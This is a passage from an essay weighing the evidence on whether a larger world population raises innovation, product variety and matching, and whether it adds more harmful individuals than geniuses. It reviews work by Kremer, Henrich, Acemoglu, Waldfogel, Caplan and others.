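The individual figures are much less reliable. Most come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls its numbers for most countries before 1500 "little more than guesses". McEvedy and Jones preferred their world total for AD 1 partly because it fitted a rising exponential curve. Kremer had considered this problem and pointed out that fitting estimates to steady exponential growth would hide the acceleration he was looking for. But Guinnane also argues that McEvedy and Jones often guessed a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. Such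 guesses are a bad basis for testing whether population and technology rise together. Kremer got similar results from three other sets of estimates, but these are a weaker check than they seem because McEvedy and Jones kept their world totals close to earlier ones.

Even perfectly accurate historical figures would cover only one world, which makes it hard to separate the effect of population from other causes. Writing, trade and cities spread as the population grew, and any of them could have sped up invention.

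Kremer's history is also hard to reconcile with the difficulty parameter, β, of 3.1. He puts land's share of output in a poor farming economy at up to a third. At a third, supporting twice as many people on the same land at the same income requires about 26% higher productivity. With β at 3.1, each further percentage gain is then about twice as hard to make, so twice as many inventors would achieve only the same percentage growth as before, and population growth wouldn't have accelerated. A smaller share for land reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Perhaps the difficulty of finding new ideas rose more slowly in the past than it does now, or something besides the number of people was speeding up invention. The long acceleration in population growth supports Simon's claim that more people invent more, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 3.7% for an extra billion.

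### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer's other, more ingenious test compares regions that had almost no contact with one another for over 11,000 years, after melting ice raised the seas around 10,000 BC and flooded the land bridges between them. He assumed that the regions started with similar technology and that larger ones held more people. By about 1500, their levels of technology differed widely.

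| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced of the four |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02–0.07 | Hunting and gathering, without either |

The four regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. If size made no difference, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24. Kremer adds Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, whose population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it.

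The one-in-24 figure is suggestive, but large landmasses differ from small ones in other ways too. Europe and Asia had wheat, cattle and horses, and a bigger area is likely to contain more species worth domesticating. Kremer's equations also greatly underestimate population density in the Americas. After he set them to match the density of Europe, Asia and Africa, they predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of his own estimate.

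Still, these regions were isolated in a way that no modern country is, which makes them useful evidence. Tasmanians could not copy anything from Europe, so any effect of their population size on their technology would show up in Tasmania.

### Tasmania and the size of toolkits

Tasmanians also lost technology they once had. Archaeologists have found bone tools there from earlier periods, but Tasmanians had stopped making them long before Europeans arrived. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, blamed the small population. In his model, everyone who learns a skill tries to copy the best practitioner. Most copies are worse than the original, but occasionally a learner improves on it, and this happens more often when there are more learners. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

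b × (ln N + 0.58) − a

Here N is the number of learners, a is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and b is how much copies vary. When a is nine times b, a population needs about 4,500 people to avoid gradually losing the skill, slightly more than the 4,000 or so who probably lived in Tasmania. An easier skill, where a is eight times b, needs only about 1,700 people, so an isolated island could lose its difficult tools while keeping its simple ones.

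Critics such as the anthropologist Dwight Read thought that Tasmanians may not have needed the missing tools. Kremer mentions that the Tasmanians probably invented a crude boat about 4,000 years ago, so a small population could still innovate.

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same effect in ten Pacific island societies. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of fishing tool, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. The sample is small, but larger populations had more kinds of tool across most of the range of population sizes.

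In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues rejected the theory. They argued that people in small societies learn many skills from their parents instead of seeking out the best practitioner, which undermines the model. They also pointed to studies of hunter-gatherers in which toolkits varied with the environment, especially the risk of running out of food, but not with population size. Henrich, Boyd and several others replied that the effect doesn't depend on everyone copying the single best person. They added that hunter-gatherers learn from neighbouring groups, so the size of one group is the wrong measure.

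That defence is reasonable, since people do trade and marry across group boundaries. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because anyone can explain a small group with many tools by saying it must have had more contacts. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by controlling who sees whose work. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving and improving the designs.

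We can learn little from the islands or the experiments about how an extra billion people would affect innovation today. In Henrich's formula, only the logarithm of the population matters, so going from 8.25 billion people to 9.25 billion would help as much as going from 4,000 Tasmanians to about 4,500. Modern communication also leaves few skills at risk of being lost for lack of people able to learn them.

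### Refugees in West Germany

After the Second World War, governments in Eastern Europe expelled millions of ethnic Germans. About 8 million of them settled in West Germany, increasing its population by almost 20%. The authorities sent many to rural counties, where bombing had destroyed fewer homes. The refugees' limited choice about where to live helps to separate the effect of their arrival from the fact that people usually move to places that are already doing well.

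In *Market Size and Spatial Growth* (2022), the economist Michael Peters compared West German counties that received many refugees with counties that received few. The counties with more refugees gained more manufacturing jobs and eventually had higher incomes per person. A growth model that Peters fitted to these differences implied that the refugees had raised income per person across West Germany by about 12% after 25 years.

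A 12% gain from 20% more people implies a population–productivity elasticity of about 0.6, twice the usual value of 0.32, and the gain came sooner than the standard model would predict. But the 12% depends on the model. A comparison of counties can't by itself show whether a factory that opened near the refugees would otherwise have opened elsewhere in Germany. Other places had also already paid to raise and educate many of the refugees, who arrived as adults, whereas an extra baby needs two decades of upbringing and schooling. West Germany was rebuilding and adopting American methods at the time, so new workers may have been unusually valuable. The study is good evidence that a larger local population can make a place more productive, but weaker evidence that it adds to the world's knowledge.

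### Drugs for an ageing baby boom

Demand for medicines provides more direct evidence about innovation. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the fact that different age groups need different drugs. As the baby boomers aged, the American market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for those that middle-aged people take grew. When the potential market for a type of drug was 1% larger, roughly 4% more new non-generic drugs appeared. Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2015), using newer data from several countries, found a much smaller response to the same increase, about 0.23%.

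Both results support the argument that more customers attract more research. But they compare kinds of drug with each other, and a company that starts work on heart disease drugs may move chemists from acne drugs, so the total amount of research could stay the same. The economics blogger Noah Smith cites Acemoglu and Linn as finding that faster population growth increases pharmaceutical innovation, but their comparison doesn't establish that.

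### Fewer workers as a reason to invent

A shortage of workers can also encourage invention. In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that nineteenth-century American firms adopted machinery faster than British ones because workers were harder to find in America. Robert Allen later proposed that high wages pushed Britain into industrializing first. Clemens and colleagues found in 2018 that American farms turned to more mechanized methods when immigration restrictions reduced the supply of Mexican workers.

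A shortage of workers should encourage inventions that replace labour and discourage those that make labour more useful. When tomato pickers are scarce, for example, a machine that picks tomatoes is worth more, but a better basket for pickers is worth less.

*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that the first effect has been larger. It relates birth rates in 107 countries in 1950 to GDP per working-age adult (aged 20 to 70) from 1970, when those babies reached working age, to 2020. Using earlier births avoids confusing population's effect on the economy with the reverse, since a booming economy attracts migrants and lengthens lives but can't change how many children people had twenty years earlier. The comparison also controls for each country's income and its numbers of younger and older adults in 1970.

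A birth rate one percentage point lower in 1950, for example 3 births per 100 people instead of 4, was associated with about 27% higher GDP per working-age adult over the following half-century. Total GDP did not detectably change. Countries with fewer births had fewer workers, but higher output per worker made up for it.

The same pattern appears within the United States. Acemoglu and colleagues divided the mainland into 722 commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work. Zones with a birth rate one point lower in 1940 had about 16% more wage growth between 1960 and 2020, after adjusting for changes in workers' age, sex, race and education. Again, total earnings didn't detectably change.

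Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to technology. They calculate that the missing workers alone would have lowered a country's GDP by roughly 10% after 30 years, but productivity rose about 16% more over that time in countries with a birth rate one point lower. These countries also exported more high-tech goods, and a larger share of their patents were in information technology. Automation's share of patents seemed to rise too, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Acemoglu and colleagues found little sign that the cause was more women in paid work, more schooling or a faster move out of farming.

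The patent results concern shares of patents, not totals. If an ageing country produced fewer patents of every kind, but software patents fell by the smallest percentage, software's share would rise even though the country was inventing less. The results therefore show that low birth rates may change what people invent, but not that they lead people to invent more.

### Soldiers and civilians

A low birth rate makes a population both smaller and older. To separate these effects, Acemoglu and colleagues used Second World War deaths in 31 countries. Civilian deaths occurred at all ages, so they mainly made populations smaller. Military deaths also made the workforce older, because most of those killed were young men.

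Losing soldiers equal to 1% of the 1935 population was associated with income per person about 10% higher in 1985. Losing the same number of civilians was associated with income about 4% lower, though that estimate could easily be due to chance. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a shortage of young workers, rather than a smaller population as such, raises productivity. They cite similar evidence from France, where regions that lost more soldiers in the First World War later produced more patents for labour-saving technology.

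The comparison among 31 countries is fragile because it adjusts only for income in 1935, and the war affected countries in ways other than the number of dead. Germany and Japan, which lost many soldiers, rebuilt quickly with American support, while Poland and Yugoslavia, which lost a great many civilians, then spent four decades under communist governments.

Even if the result is right, however, it does little to support the case for a smaller population. A loss of people that left the age structure unchanged seems, if anything, to have made the survivors poorer. A population that has levelled off at nine billion also needn't be younger than one that has levelled off at eight billion, in which case the extra billion people would not reduce the shortage of young workers that encourages automation. The findings of Acemoglu and colleagues are more relevant to the choice between a stable population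 and a shrinking one, since a shrinking population is older.

### What the critics object to

Smith thinks the idea is plausible but the evidence is weak, especially across countries, mainly because the result weakens as Acemoglu and colleagues account for other differences between countries. The table shows the gain associated with a birth rate one point lower, plus or minus two standard errors. Gains are in log points, which are close to percentages when small (23 log points is about 26%). The baseline is slightly below the 27% given earlier, which comes from a graph in the same paper.

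| Also accounting for | GDP per working-age adult, 107 countries | Wages, US commuting zones |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 23 ± 22 | 15 ± 8 |
| Education | 17 ± 22 | 12 ± 6 |
| Urbanization | 21 ± 22 | 15 ± 8 |
| Region | 17 ± 24 | 13 ± 6 |
| All of these at once | 4 ± 24 | 7 ± 4 |

NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the relationships as robust to controls for education, urbanization and region. That description is fair for American wages. Across countries, the estimate stays fairly stable with one control at a time, but none of those estimates is clearly different from zero, and the estimate with all the controls is close to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues respond that so many controls leave too little variation between countries to measure anything. When they divide the fifty years into two periods, which gives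 them more data, the estimate with all controls is 11 ± 12.

Smith suspects that the controls they left out matter too. They did not control for political and economic institutions, even though Acemoglu won a Nobel prize for work on how these shape prosperity. Countries with good institutions in 1950 might have had both lower birth rates and faster growth afterwards.

Smith also warns that "no detectable change" in total GDP does not mean no change. The margin of error runs from about 22% lower to about 30% higher. Seager, however, in *The Technology Connection*, a column for the campaign group Population Connection, describes the negative impact as "None. Zero. Zip".

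His main worry about the American results is that people move. Low birth rates in 1940 were typical of cities such as Boston and San Francisco, which later became centres of biotechnology and software. Talented people left places like Gary, Indiana, to work there, and their arrival would have raised wages whatever the birth rate had been. Acemoglu and colleagues adjust wages for education, but education is a crude measure of talent. A company can also invent a robot in Boston and install it in Gary, so a local shortage of workers needn't explain where inventions happen. The timing supports Acemoglu and colleagues, because wages didn't start to differ until the smaller generations reached working age. But the migration of graduates to a few cities also accelerated after 1970, so the timing isn't conclusive.

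Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes at length, objects to using these results to predict the future because even the low fertility of the past was mild by today's standards. A population with 1.56 births per woman still has about 40% of its original size after a century of decline, while one with 0.75 has about 3.5%. Both count as "low fertility" in a regression, but hardly any firm has had to cope with the lower rate.

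Acemoglu and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the coming changes lie outside the range of the historical evidence. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) cites a forecast that China's working-age population will fall from 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100, and raises the question of whether even China's lead in robotics can compensate. Acemoglu and colleagues find an effect of about the usual size among countries that already had low fertility and long lives by 1990. But even those countries' birth rates, measured in 1950 and 1975, were far above South Korea's today.

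### Two studies that found the opposite

Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and David Powell (2023) found that American states with faster-ageing populations had slower economic growth between 1980 and 2010. Fumio Hayashi (2025) found that, among countries with low fertility and high life expectancy, those with more old people relative to young ones grew more slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues reran both analyses.

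In the study by Maestas and colleagues, a 10% rise in the share of people over 60 lowered growth in GDP per person by about 5.5% over a decade. The effect almost vanished when Acemoglu and colleagues removed the controls for each state's mix of industries. When they kept those controls but left out Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC, it fell by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. That is a fair criticism, but Acemoglu and colleagues' own country result is no more robust, since adding controls weakens it.

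Hayashi found that countries with older populations grew more slowly, and Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this result. The negative effect disappeared when they instead related growth to how much older the population had become, which they consider the more standard approach. Which comparison is better depends on how ageing affects an economy. If young people do most of the research, as Hayashi argues, a country that stays old should keep growing slowly even after it stops ageing. The idea production function implies the same, so Hayashi's comparison is the more natural test of it. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that young workers are more likely to do manual jobs that machines can take over. Both claims could be true, because a small number of young people may produce many of the new ideas even though most are not researchers.

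### Why comparing countries can't settle the question

Kremer illustrates the underlying problem by comparing Belgium with Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Belgium had far fewer people but was much richer, because it had the schools and institutions to use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere. The world as a whole can't borrow technology from outside, so it depends on what its own people invent.

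Suppose the standard model is right, with an elasticity of 0.32, and a country of 10 million people doubles its population. World population rises by about 0.12%, so productivity eventually rises by about 0.04%. Every country shares that gain, so an economist who compares the country with its neighbours will find no benefit from the extra people. The disadvantages of crowding, such as less farmland and machinery per worker, fall mostly on the country itself, so they do show up in the comparison.

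Comparisons between countries are therefore biased against finding that population helps innovation, and better data wouldn't correct this. They also miss some of the harm, because carbon dioxide crosses borders too. Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless say their results contradict models in which larger populations drive growth. That conclusion is too strong, because Kremer and Jones were describing the whole world's supply of inventors. The results do count against the view that each country depends on its own supply.

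The same reasoning limits how far labour scarcity can compensate for a shortage of inventors. A country short of young workers can buy robots that engineers elsewhere designed. If every country is short of young workers, somebody still has to design the robots, and no comparison between countries can show whether a greater incentive to automate makes up for having fewer engineers.

Kremer concluded that even if more births would benefit the world, each country does better by letting others raise the additional inventors and then using what they invent. He also cautioned that his model shouldn't be "taken as a call for increased population", because it leaves out exhaustible resources.

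### Where better evidence could come from

Researchers can learn more from episodes in which ideas stopped crossing borders than from comparing Belgium with Zaire, because these episodes show what people lose when a large part of the world's researchers effectively disappears. During the First World War, scientists on each side lost access to the other side's journals and conferences. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) found that scientists who had relied on the best foreign research then published less in leading journals and produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination. Their study doesn't show how many discoveries an extra million researchers would make. The Cold War divided some fields for much longer, so it could show how the losses build up.

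Economists could also compare problems, such as diseases, instead of places. The number of patients changes at a different rate for each disease, so they could relate each disease's worldwide patient count to the number of new treatments developed for it worldwide. To avoid the weakness in Acemoglu and Linn's study, they would have to check whether more research on diseases with growing numbers of patients meant less research on others.

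Archaeologists could use ancient DNA or the number of dated campsites, rather than tools, to estimate how many people lived on many more isolated islands in the distant past. That would answer Guinnane's objection and give Kremer's test more than four regions. Researchers could more easily judge the claim that scarcity encourages invention if they counted all the useful inventions that followed a fall in births, including any that people stopped making.

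## Whether a larger population supports more niches and better matches

A larger population might benefit people even if it never discovered anything new. Crawford argues that a society with more people offers more cuisines, musical genres and kinds of job, and gives each person a better chance of finding the right spouse or business partner. Someone with a one-in-a-million interest could form a small club in a city of ten million, and has about 8,000 fellow enthusiasts worldwide.

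### How many people a niche needs

Most products have a fixed cost, which stays the same however many people buy them. Geruso and Spears give the example of an online newsletter, whose author spends as long on each post for 10 paying subscribers as for 10,000. A niche exists only when enough people share a taste to cover the fixed cost of serving it.

Suppose a magazine needs 5,000 subscribers and appeals to one person in a million. In a world of 4 billion people it would have at most 4,000 subscribers and would fail. In a world of 8 billion it could have 8,000 and succeed. Each subscriber then benefits from the others, because the magazine would not exist without them.

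An extra billion people today would do much less than that doubling. With 8.25 billion people, such a magazine can already serve any taste shared by at least one person in 1.65 million. With 9.25 billion, the limit moves to one in 1.85 million. Only people whose tastes fall between those limits would gain their first magazine, and each of those tastes has only about 5,000 followers. People with more common tastes might get a second or third magazine, which is worth less to them than the first.

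Some niches, such as treatment for rare cancers, matter far more than magazines. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025), Spears recalls that his mother had a rare cancer that no hospital near home could treat, so the family drove to a bigger city that had a specialist.

### Radio stations, restaurants and groceries

Economists usually measure the value of variety by comparing cities, since people mostly shop, eat out and listen to the radio near home. Waldfogel's *Preference Externalities* (1999) compared 246 American radio markets. Each extra million people was associated with about two more stations and one more format, such as jazz or talk. But the share of people listening at any moment rose by only 0.2 percentage points, from an average of about 16%. Most of the new stations' listeners would otherwise have listened to another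 station, which they presumably found tolerable but liked less.

In *Cities and product variety*, Schiff (2015) counted 127,000 restaurants in 726 American cities. Restaurants increase in proportion to population, but cuisines increase much more slowly because many of the additional restaurants serve pizza or Chinese food. Cities with a rare cuisine usually have all the common ones too.

Handbury and Weinstein (2015), in *Goods Prices and Availability in Cities*, used barcode data on purchases by 33,000 households to estimate the value of variety. New York has about 46 times as many people as Des Moines, Iowa, and about four times as many kinds of grocery product. Shoppers in Des Moines pay nearly 3% less for identical goods, but Handbury and Weinstein estimate that groceries there effectively cost about 4% more than in New York after accounting for the products shoppers can't buy. Quadrupling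 the choice is therefore worth only a few percent of a grocery bill, because most of the products missing in Des Moines resemble ones already sold there.

The table applies these city estimates to a population that doubles and to one that grows by 12%, roughly an extra billion people worldwide.

| | Population doubles | Population grows 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | +100% | +12% |
| Cuisines | +27% to +40% | +4% to +6% |
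| Grocery products on sale | +20% | +3% |
| Cost of groceries, adjusted for variety | −0.8% | −0.1% |

A bigger market doesn't always bring more variety. Anderson and Waldfogel observe in *Preference Externalities in Media Markets* that a city tends to support only one daily newspaper. A paper with more readers can hire more reporters without charging each reader more, so the leading paper improves and its rivals struggle. Crawford's example of lavish films and games, which need mass audiences, may work the same way. A larger population could produce more expensive blockbusters without producing more kinds of film.

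### When newcomers want something else

Extra people help support a niche only if they share the taste for it. Waldfogel found that two radio formats accounted for just over half of black Americans' listening but less than 2.5% of everyone else's. An extra million black residents was associated with about seven more stations aimed at black listeners, but an extra million white residents was associated with slightly fewer.

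Waldfogel uses apples and bananas to explain how newcomers can even reduce some people's choices. Suppose a fruit shop needs ten customers to stay open. Five people eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so the town has an apple shop. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana shop can now attract ten customers, so the apple shop loses half its customers and closes, leaving the apple eaters without a shop.

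The radio figures suggest that this happens, but they don't show how often. In the 1999 estimates, an extra million black residents was associated with about 13 fewer stations aimed at white listeners, an implausibly large effect in markets that average 24.5 stations in total. In the journal version, Waldfogel (2003) is more cautious, describing the effects between groups as much smaller than those within groups and inconsistent in direction.

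Mazzolari and Neumark (2012), in *Immigration and Product Diversity*, found that immigration to California in the 1990s was associated with a wider range of ethnic restaurants, but also with fewer stand-alone shops and more big-box stores. Part of the gain in restaurants seems to have come from immigrants' skill at cooking food from their home countries. Extra births wouldn't bring that gain unless the children grew up with cuisines new to others.

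### Partners and rivals

One reader of Crawford's essay doubted that a larger crowd makes it easier to find the right person, because the number of unsuitable people grows in proportion. The reader also argued that a world with a hundred times as many lyricists may have a hundred times as many songwriters who want to hire them. Crawford replied that people sort into niches instead of competing for a single prize. If there is only one songwriter and one lyricist, they more or less have to work together, but a hundred of each can pair up by style.

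Who is right depends on how much people agree about who is desirable. *Random Matching Markets with Correlated Preferences* (2026) describes both cases for a market with n men and n women, matched so that no two people would both rather leave their partners for each other. Boris Pittel showed in 1989 that if everyone's tastes are unrelated, men on average get about their log n-th choice in the matching most favourable to men, and about their n/log n-th choice in the one most favourable to women.

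With 1,000 people on each side, men get about their 7th choice at best and their 145th at worst. With a million on each side, they get about their 14th at best and their 72,000th at worst. The worst case is therefore in the top 7% of their choices in the larger market, compared with the top 15% in the smaller one, which supports Crawford.

If tastes are similar, large markets pair people of nearly equal rank. Someone halfway down everyone's list marries someone else halfway down, whether the market has a thousand people or a million. *Random Matching Markets with Correlated Preferences* proves this for tastes that are correlated "however weakly", but that phrase makes the result sound more general than it is. In the standard model of correlated rankings, each person places a candidate only a few positions from the shared order, however long the list, so in a market of a million everyone's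 ranking is almost the same. Real people agree about some things, such as the value of kindness, and disagree about others, such as whether to live on a farm. A larger population helps them find better matches where they disagree.

Nobody can compare a million candidates, though, so the reader's point about search is stronger than the one about rivals. Suppose one person in a thousand would suit you and you get to know 200 possible partners. Your chance of meeting at least one who suits you is 18%, and doubling the population doesn't change that if you still meet only 200. A dating site that doubled the share of suitable people among those you meet would raise the chance to 33%.

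Crawford answered that software has made people much easier to find. His critic pointed out that about 12% of Americans say they have no close friends, four times the share thirty years earlier. The American population grew by about a third over that time. Friendship could have declined for many other reasons, but evidently neither more people nor better software guarantees good matches.

Job markets provide better evidence for Crawford. Petrongolo and Pissarides (2006), in *Scale effects in markets with search*, studied unemployed people in Britain. Those in larger markets didn't receive job offers more often, but the offers paid better. They became choosier and ended up with higher wages, though they took just as long to find work.

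Danish singles also seem to value a large pool of partners. *Marriage and the city* (Gautier, Svarer and Teulings, 2010) reports that they accept high housing costs to live in cities, where they can meet more people, and tend to leave after marrying. Attractive singles gain the most and are the most likely to move to cities, as we would expect if people partly agree about who is attractive.

Both studies compare places within a country, so they show the value of having more people within reach. People can get that benefit by moving somewhere more populous, but extra births today would not help a thirty-year-old find a spouse of about the same age.

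### Status stays scarce

Positional goods are things people value because others don't have them, such as a place at the most prestigious university. Another reader objected that a larger population increases competition for these goods, which offsets some of the gain from sharing ideas. If the number of prizes is fixed, a 12% larger population cuts each person's chance of winning one by about 11%. If the number of prizes grows in proportion to the population, as the number of places in the top tenth does, each person's chance stays the same.

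Crawford's reply about niches also helps here. A person who will never be famous can be the best-known breeder of an obscure orchid, and a larger population supports more such hobbies, each with its own prizes. But this helps only people who value recognition within their hobby. Many parents want their child to attend a famous university, and more hobbies don't add places there.

### Reaching the people already here

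The magazine can gain potential subscribers through wider access as well as population growth. Suppose poverty, language and poor internet access keep half the world's 8.25 billion people out of its market. It then has 4,125 potential subscribers and fails. An extra billion people with the same rate of access would raise that to 4,625, which is still too few. Raising access from 50% to 61% at the current population would give it enough subscribers to survive.

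Lower fixed costs help even more. If publishing online instead of on paper reduces the number of subscribers a magazine needs from 5,000 to 500, it can serve a taste ten times as rare. A printed magazine could do that only in a world with ten times as many people. Cheaper production also protects people with minority tastes from the effects of newcomers. In Waldfogel's example, if a fruit shop could survive on one customer, the apple eaters would keep their shop.

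Shops and transport can also partly make up for a small local population. Feenstra, Xu and Antoniades (2019), in *What is the Price of Tea in China?*, found that larger cities have more variety in both China and the United States, but that the cost of the goods they studied, adjusted for variety, falls with city size about seven times as much in China. They link the difference to manufacturers' sales and shops being spread less evenly across Chinese cities. Small American towns already get much of what large ones have. Living closer together can increase the variety of things that don't travel, such as restaurant meals. Schiff estimates that a city with twice the density but the same population has about 12–16% more cuisines, although the effect is clear only in cities that cover a large area.

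*The Rise of Niche Consumption* shows how much variety can increase without a much larger population. Over about 15 years, each household bought a narrower range of products, but households' choices differed more from one another. In the paper's model, this happened because the growing number of products on sale let people buy things closer to their tastes, an improvement worth about half a percent a year in the categories studied. By Handbury and Weinstein's estimate, an extra billion people would bring a one-time benefit about equal to three months of that trend.

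### Languages and cuisines

More people may also mean fewer cultures if they are all in contact. The world has about 7,000 living languages, and more than 800 are spoken in Papua New Guinea, which has about 0.1% of the world's people. Mountains and forests kept its communities apart for thousands of years. In 2021 Lindell Bromham and colleagues studied 6,511 languages and projected that the rate of language loss could triple within 40 years. Languages were more endangered where there were more roads and where people spent longer at school.

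Many of the cuisines that Crawford credits to a larger society have a similar origin. Separate and much smaller populations developed Ethiopian and Thai cooking, and migration and trade later brought both to the same street in Chicago. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Creative Destruction* (2002) that trade makes countries more alike while giving people in each one more choice. Diners benefit, but the added choice depends partly on cultures that formed in isolation, and a connected world may create fewer of those.

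This objection is mainly about contact, however, rather than the number of people. If roads and schools stayed the same, a small language with 12% more speakers would be slightly safer. Online communities also develop their own slang, music and customs, although nobody has a good way to weigh a new musical genre against a lost language. Languages died out while the population rose eightfold in two centuries, which shows that population growth alone doesn't make the world culturally richer, but the evidence doesn't show that an extra billion people would make it poorer.

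### What the extra variety is worth

If all spending worked like groceries, and average output were $15,000 as before, one more person would give everyone else extra variety worth about $165 a year in total, compared with estimates of $2,500 to $4,800 for ideas. An extra person's direct emissions of 4.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would cancel the gain from variety if each tonne did about $37 of damage. Variety can therefore add a little to the case for a larger population, but it isn't enough to justify one on its own.

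The $165 could be too low. Comparing New York with Des Moines misses products that no one makes because the whole world has too few buyers, and one such product might matter more to someone with a rare disease than every kind of breakfast cereal. But the earlier argument that larger markets pay for more research already covers most of that benefit. Many growth models also represent new ideas as new products, so adding the two estimates would count some benefits twice.

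Books could provide a better test than groceries, because a book written in Danish is hard to sell outside Denmark. Researchers could compare languages whose speakers have similar incomes but differ greatly in number, count the titles on obscure subjects in each, and ask readers what they would pay for the missing ones. For matching, they could study dating sites or job boards that merge two regions' users. The merger enlarges the pool but keeps the ratio of rivals to candidates about the same, so any increase in how long relationships or jobs last would show the benefit of a larger pool.

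## Whether extra people bring harmful individuals as well as geniuses

A larger population makes it easier for people with rare tastes to find one another, but it also contains more people with dangerous tastes. The ecological economist Herman Daly made this point against Julian Simon, writing that if more births make another Einstein or Mozart more likely, "the chances of getting another Hitler or Caligula likewise increase".

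Daly reviewed *The Ultimate Resource* in 1982, and McDonagh reprinted the review in *A Reply to Herman Daly's criticism of Julian Simon's The Ultimate Resource*. Daly gave "zero weight" to the idea that more births among the poor would produce another Einstein or Mozart, and wondered in brackets whether the same applied to a Hitler or Caligula. It may not, because a physicist needs years of schooling that a violent man does not. Extra people with little chance of an education might therefore add few discoveries but still commit as many crimes as anyone else.

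### Caplan's reply

Bryan Caplan answered Daly in 2009 in *The Expected Human*, a post now on Bet On It. He began with the existence of civilization, arguing that nothing would be left if people destroyed more than they created, so creation must have exceeded destruction on average. Crawford gave a similar answer to a reader who worried that a larger population would bring more jerks as well as more geniuses. He thought that one jerk could hardly do as much harm as one genius does good, and that even with people like Hitler and Stalin, the good has outweighed the harm.

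The historical record supports the view that people create more than they destroy, at least for harms that leave survivors. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's people, and within a few decades the survivors were richer and longer-lived than anyone before them. But the record provides little evidence about harms that leave no survivors. If a hundred planets each had a 50% chance of destroying themselves this century, about fifty would survive. People on those planets could all correctly observe that creation had exceeded destruction, but they would be badly wrong to conclude that their planet had been safe.

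Caplan's second step concerns the marginal person, the one a slightly larger population would add. He proposes checking whether that person is self-supporting over a lifetime, and expects that even most people on the minimum wage are. This is a poor test of how someone affects others, since Hitler, who grew rich from book royalties, would have passed it. A self-supporting person pays for what they consume, which by itself leaves everyone else about as well off as before.

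Caplan ends by considering externalities, both positive and negative. He concedes that an additional person probably adds less than the average one, because each further good thing is worth slightly less and each further bad thing hurts slightly more. He then asks whether this could plausibly make the additional person's expected value negative, which is a fair question but doesn't answer Daly.

### What doubles when the population doubles

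If good and harm both grow in proportion to population, a larger population increases the net effect but doesn't change whether it is positive or negative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average person does $5,000 of good to others over a lifetime and $3,000 of harm. Eight billion people would then produce a net benefit of $16 trillion, and sixteen billion would produce $32 trillion. If the average harm were $6,000 instead, there would be a net loss, and doubling the population would double it.

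Halving the population at random would remove, on average, half of the murderers and dictators, but it would also have a 50% chance of removing Mozart. One Econlib reader missed this in 2006, arguing that halving the population would be more likely to remove the bad people because there were many murderers and dictators but only one Mozart. It would almost certainly remove some of the bad people, but the expected share removed is the same for both groups.

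Anyone who makes Daly's objection therefore has to explain why harm would grow faster than good, and Simon's side has to explain why good would grow faster. The table shows how each person is affected when the population doubles and the share of dangerous people stays the same.

| | Number of cases | People whom each case affects | Effect on each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murders | Doubles | Same | Risk unchanged |
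| Tyrants, with the same number of states | Same | Doubles | Risk unchanged |
| Inventions | Up to double | Everyone | Productivity eventually 25% higher |
| Acts that could destroy civilization | Doubles | Everyone | Risk roughly doubles |

An invention can reach everybody, while a murderer's victims are few however large the population is. A population with twice as many murderers can also have twice as many police officers. This gives the larger population an advantage, and people's behaviour adds to it. As a post on Cafe Hayek (2009) points out, most people try to stop a mass murderer, whereas many help to spread Mozart's music.

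But harmful ideas are also non-rival. A political movement can copy another country's methods of repression as easily as a hospital can copy a vaccine recipe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes ideologies among the inventions that might devastate civilization, and notes that people can invent but "cannot un-invent". Useful ideas have spread further so far, but non-rivalry does not guarantee this.

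### Tyrants need a state

Brandon Berg, commenting on Caplan's post at Econlib, argued against Daly that a person generally has to run a country to do as much damage as Hitler, and that the number of countries doesn't depend much on the number of people. Berg wrote that the number of serial killers may grow with the population, but that they do far less damage.

A population of sixteen billion needn't have twice as many dictators as one of eight billion. But if the number of dictators stayed the same, each would rule twice as many people, so the number of victims could still double. Each person's chance of living under a dictator would then stay the same.

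The most ruthless candidates also face more competition in a larger population, so the winners might be worse, but the effect should be small. If ruthlessness followed a bell curve and the most ruthless person always won, the winner would be about 5.5 standard deviations above average in a country of 50 million and about 5.6 in a country of 100 million.

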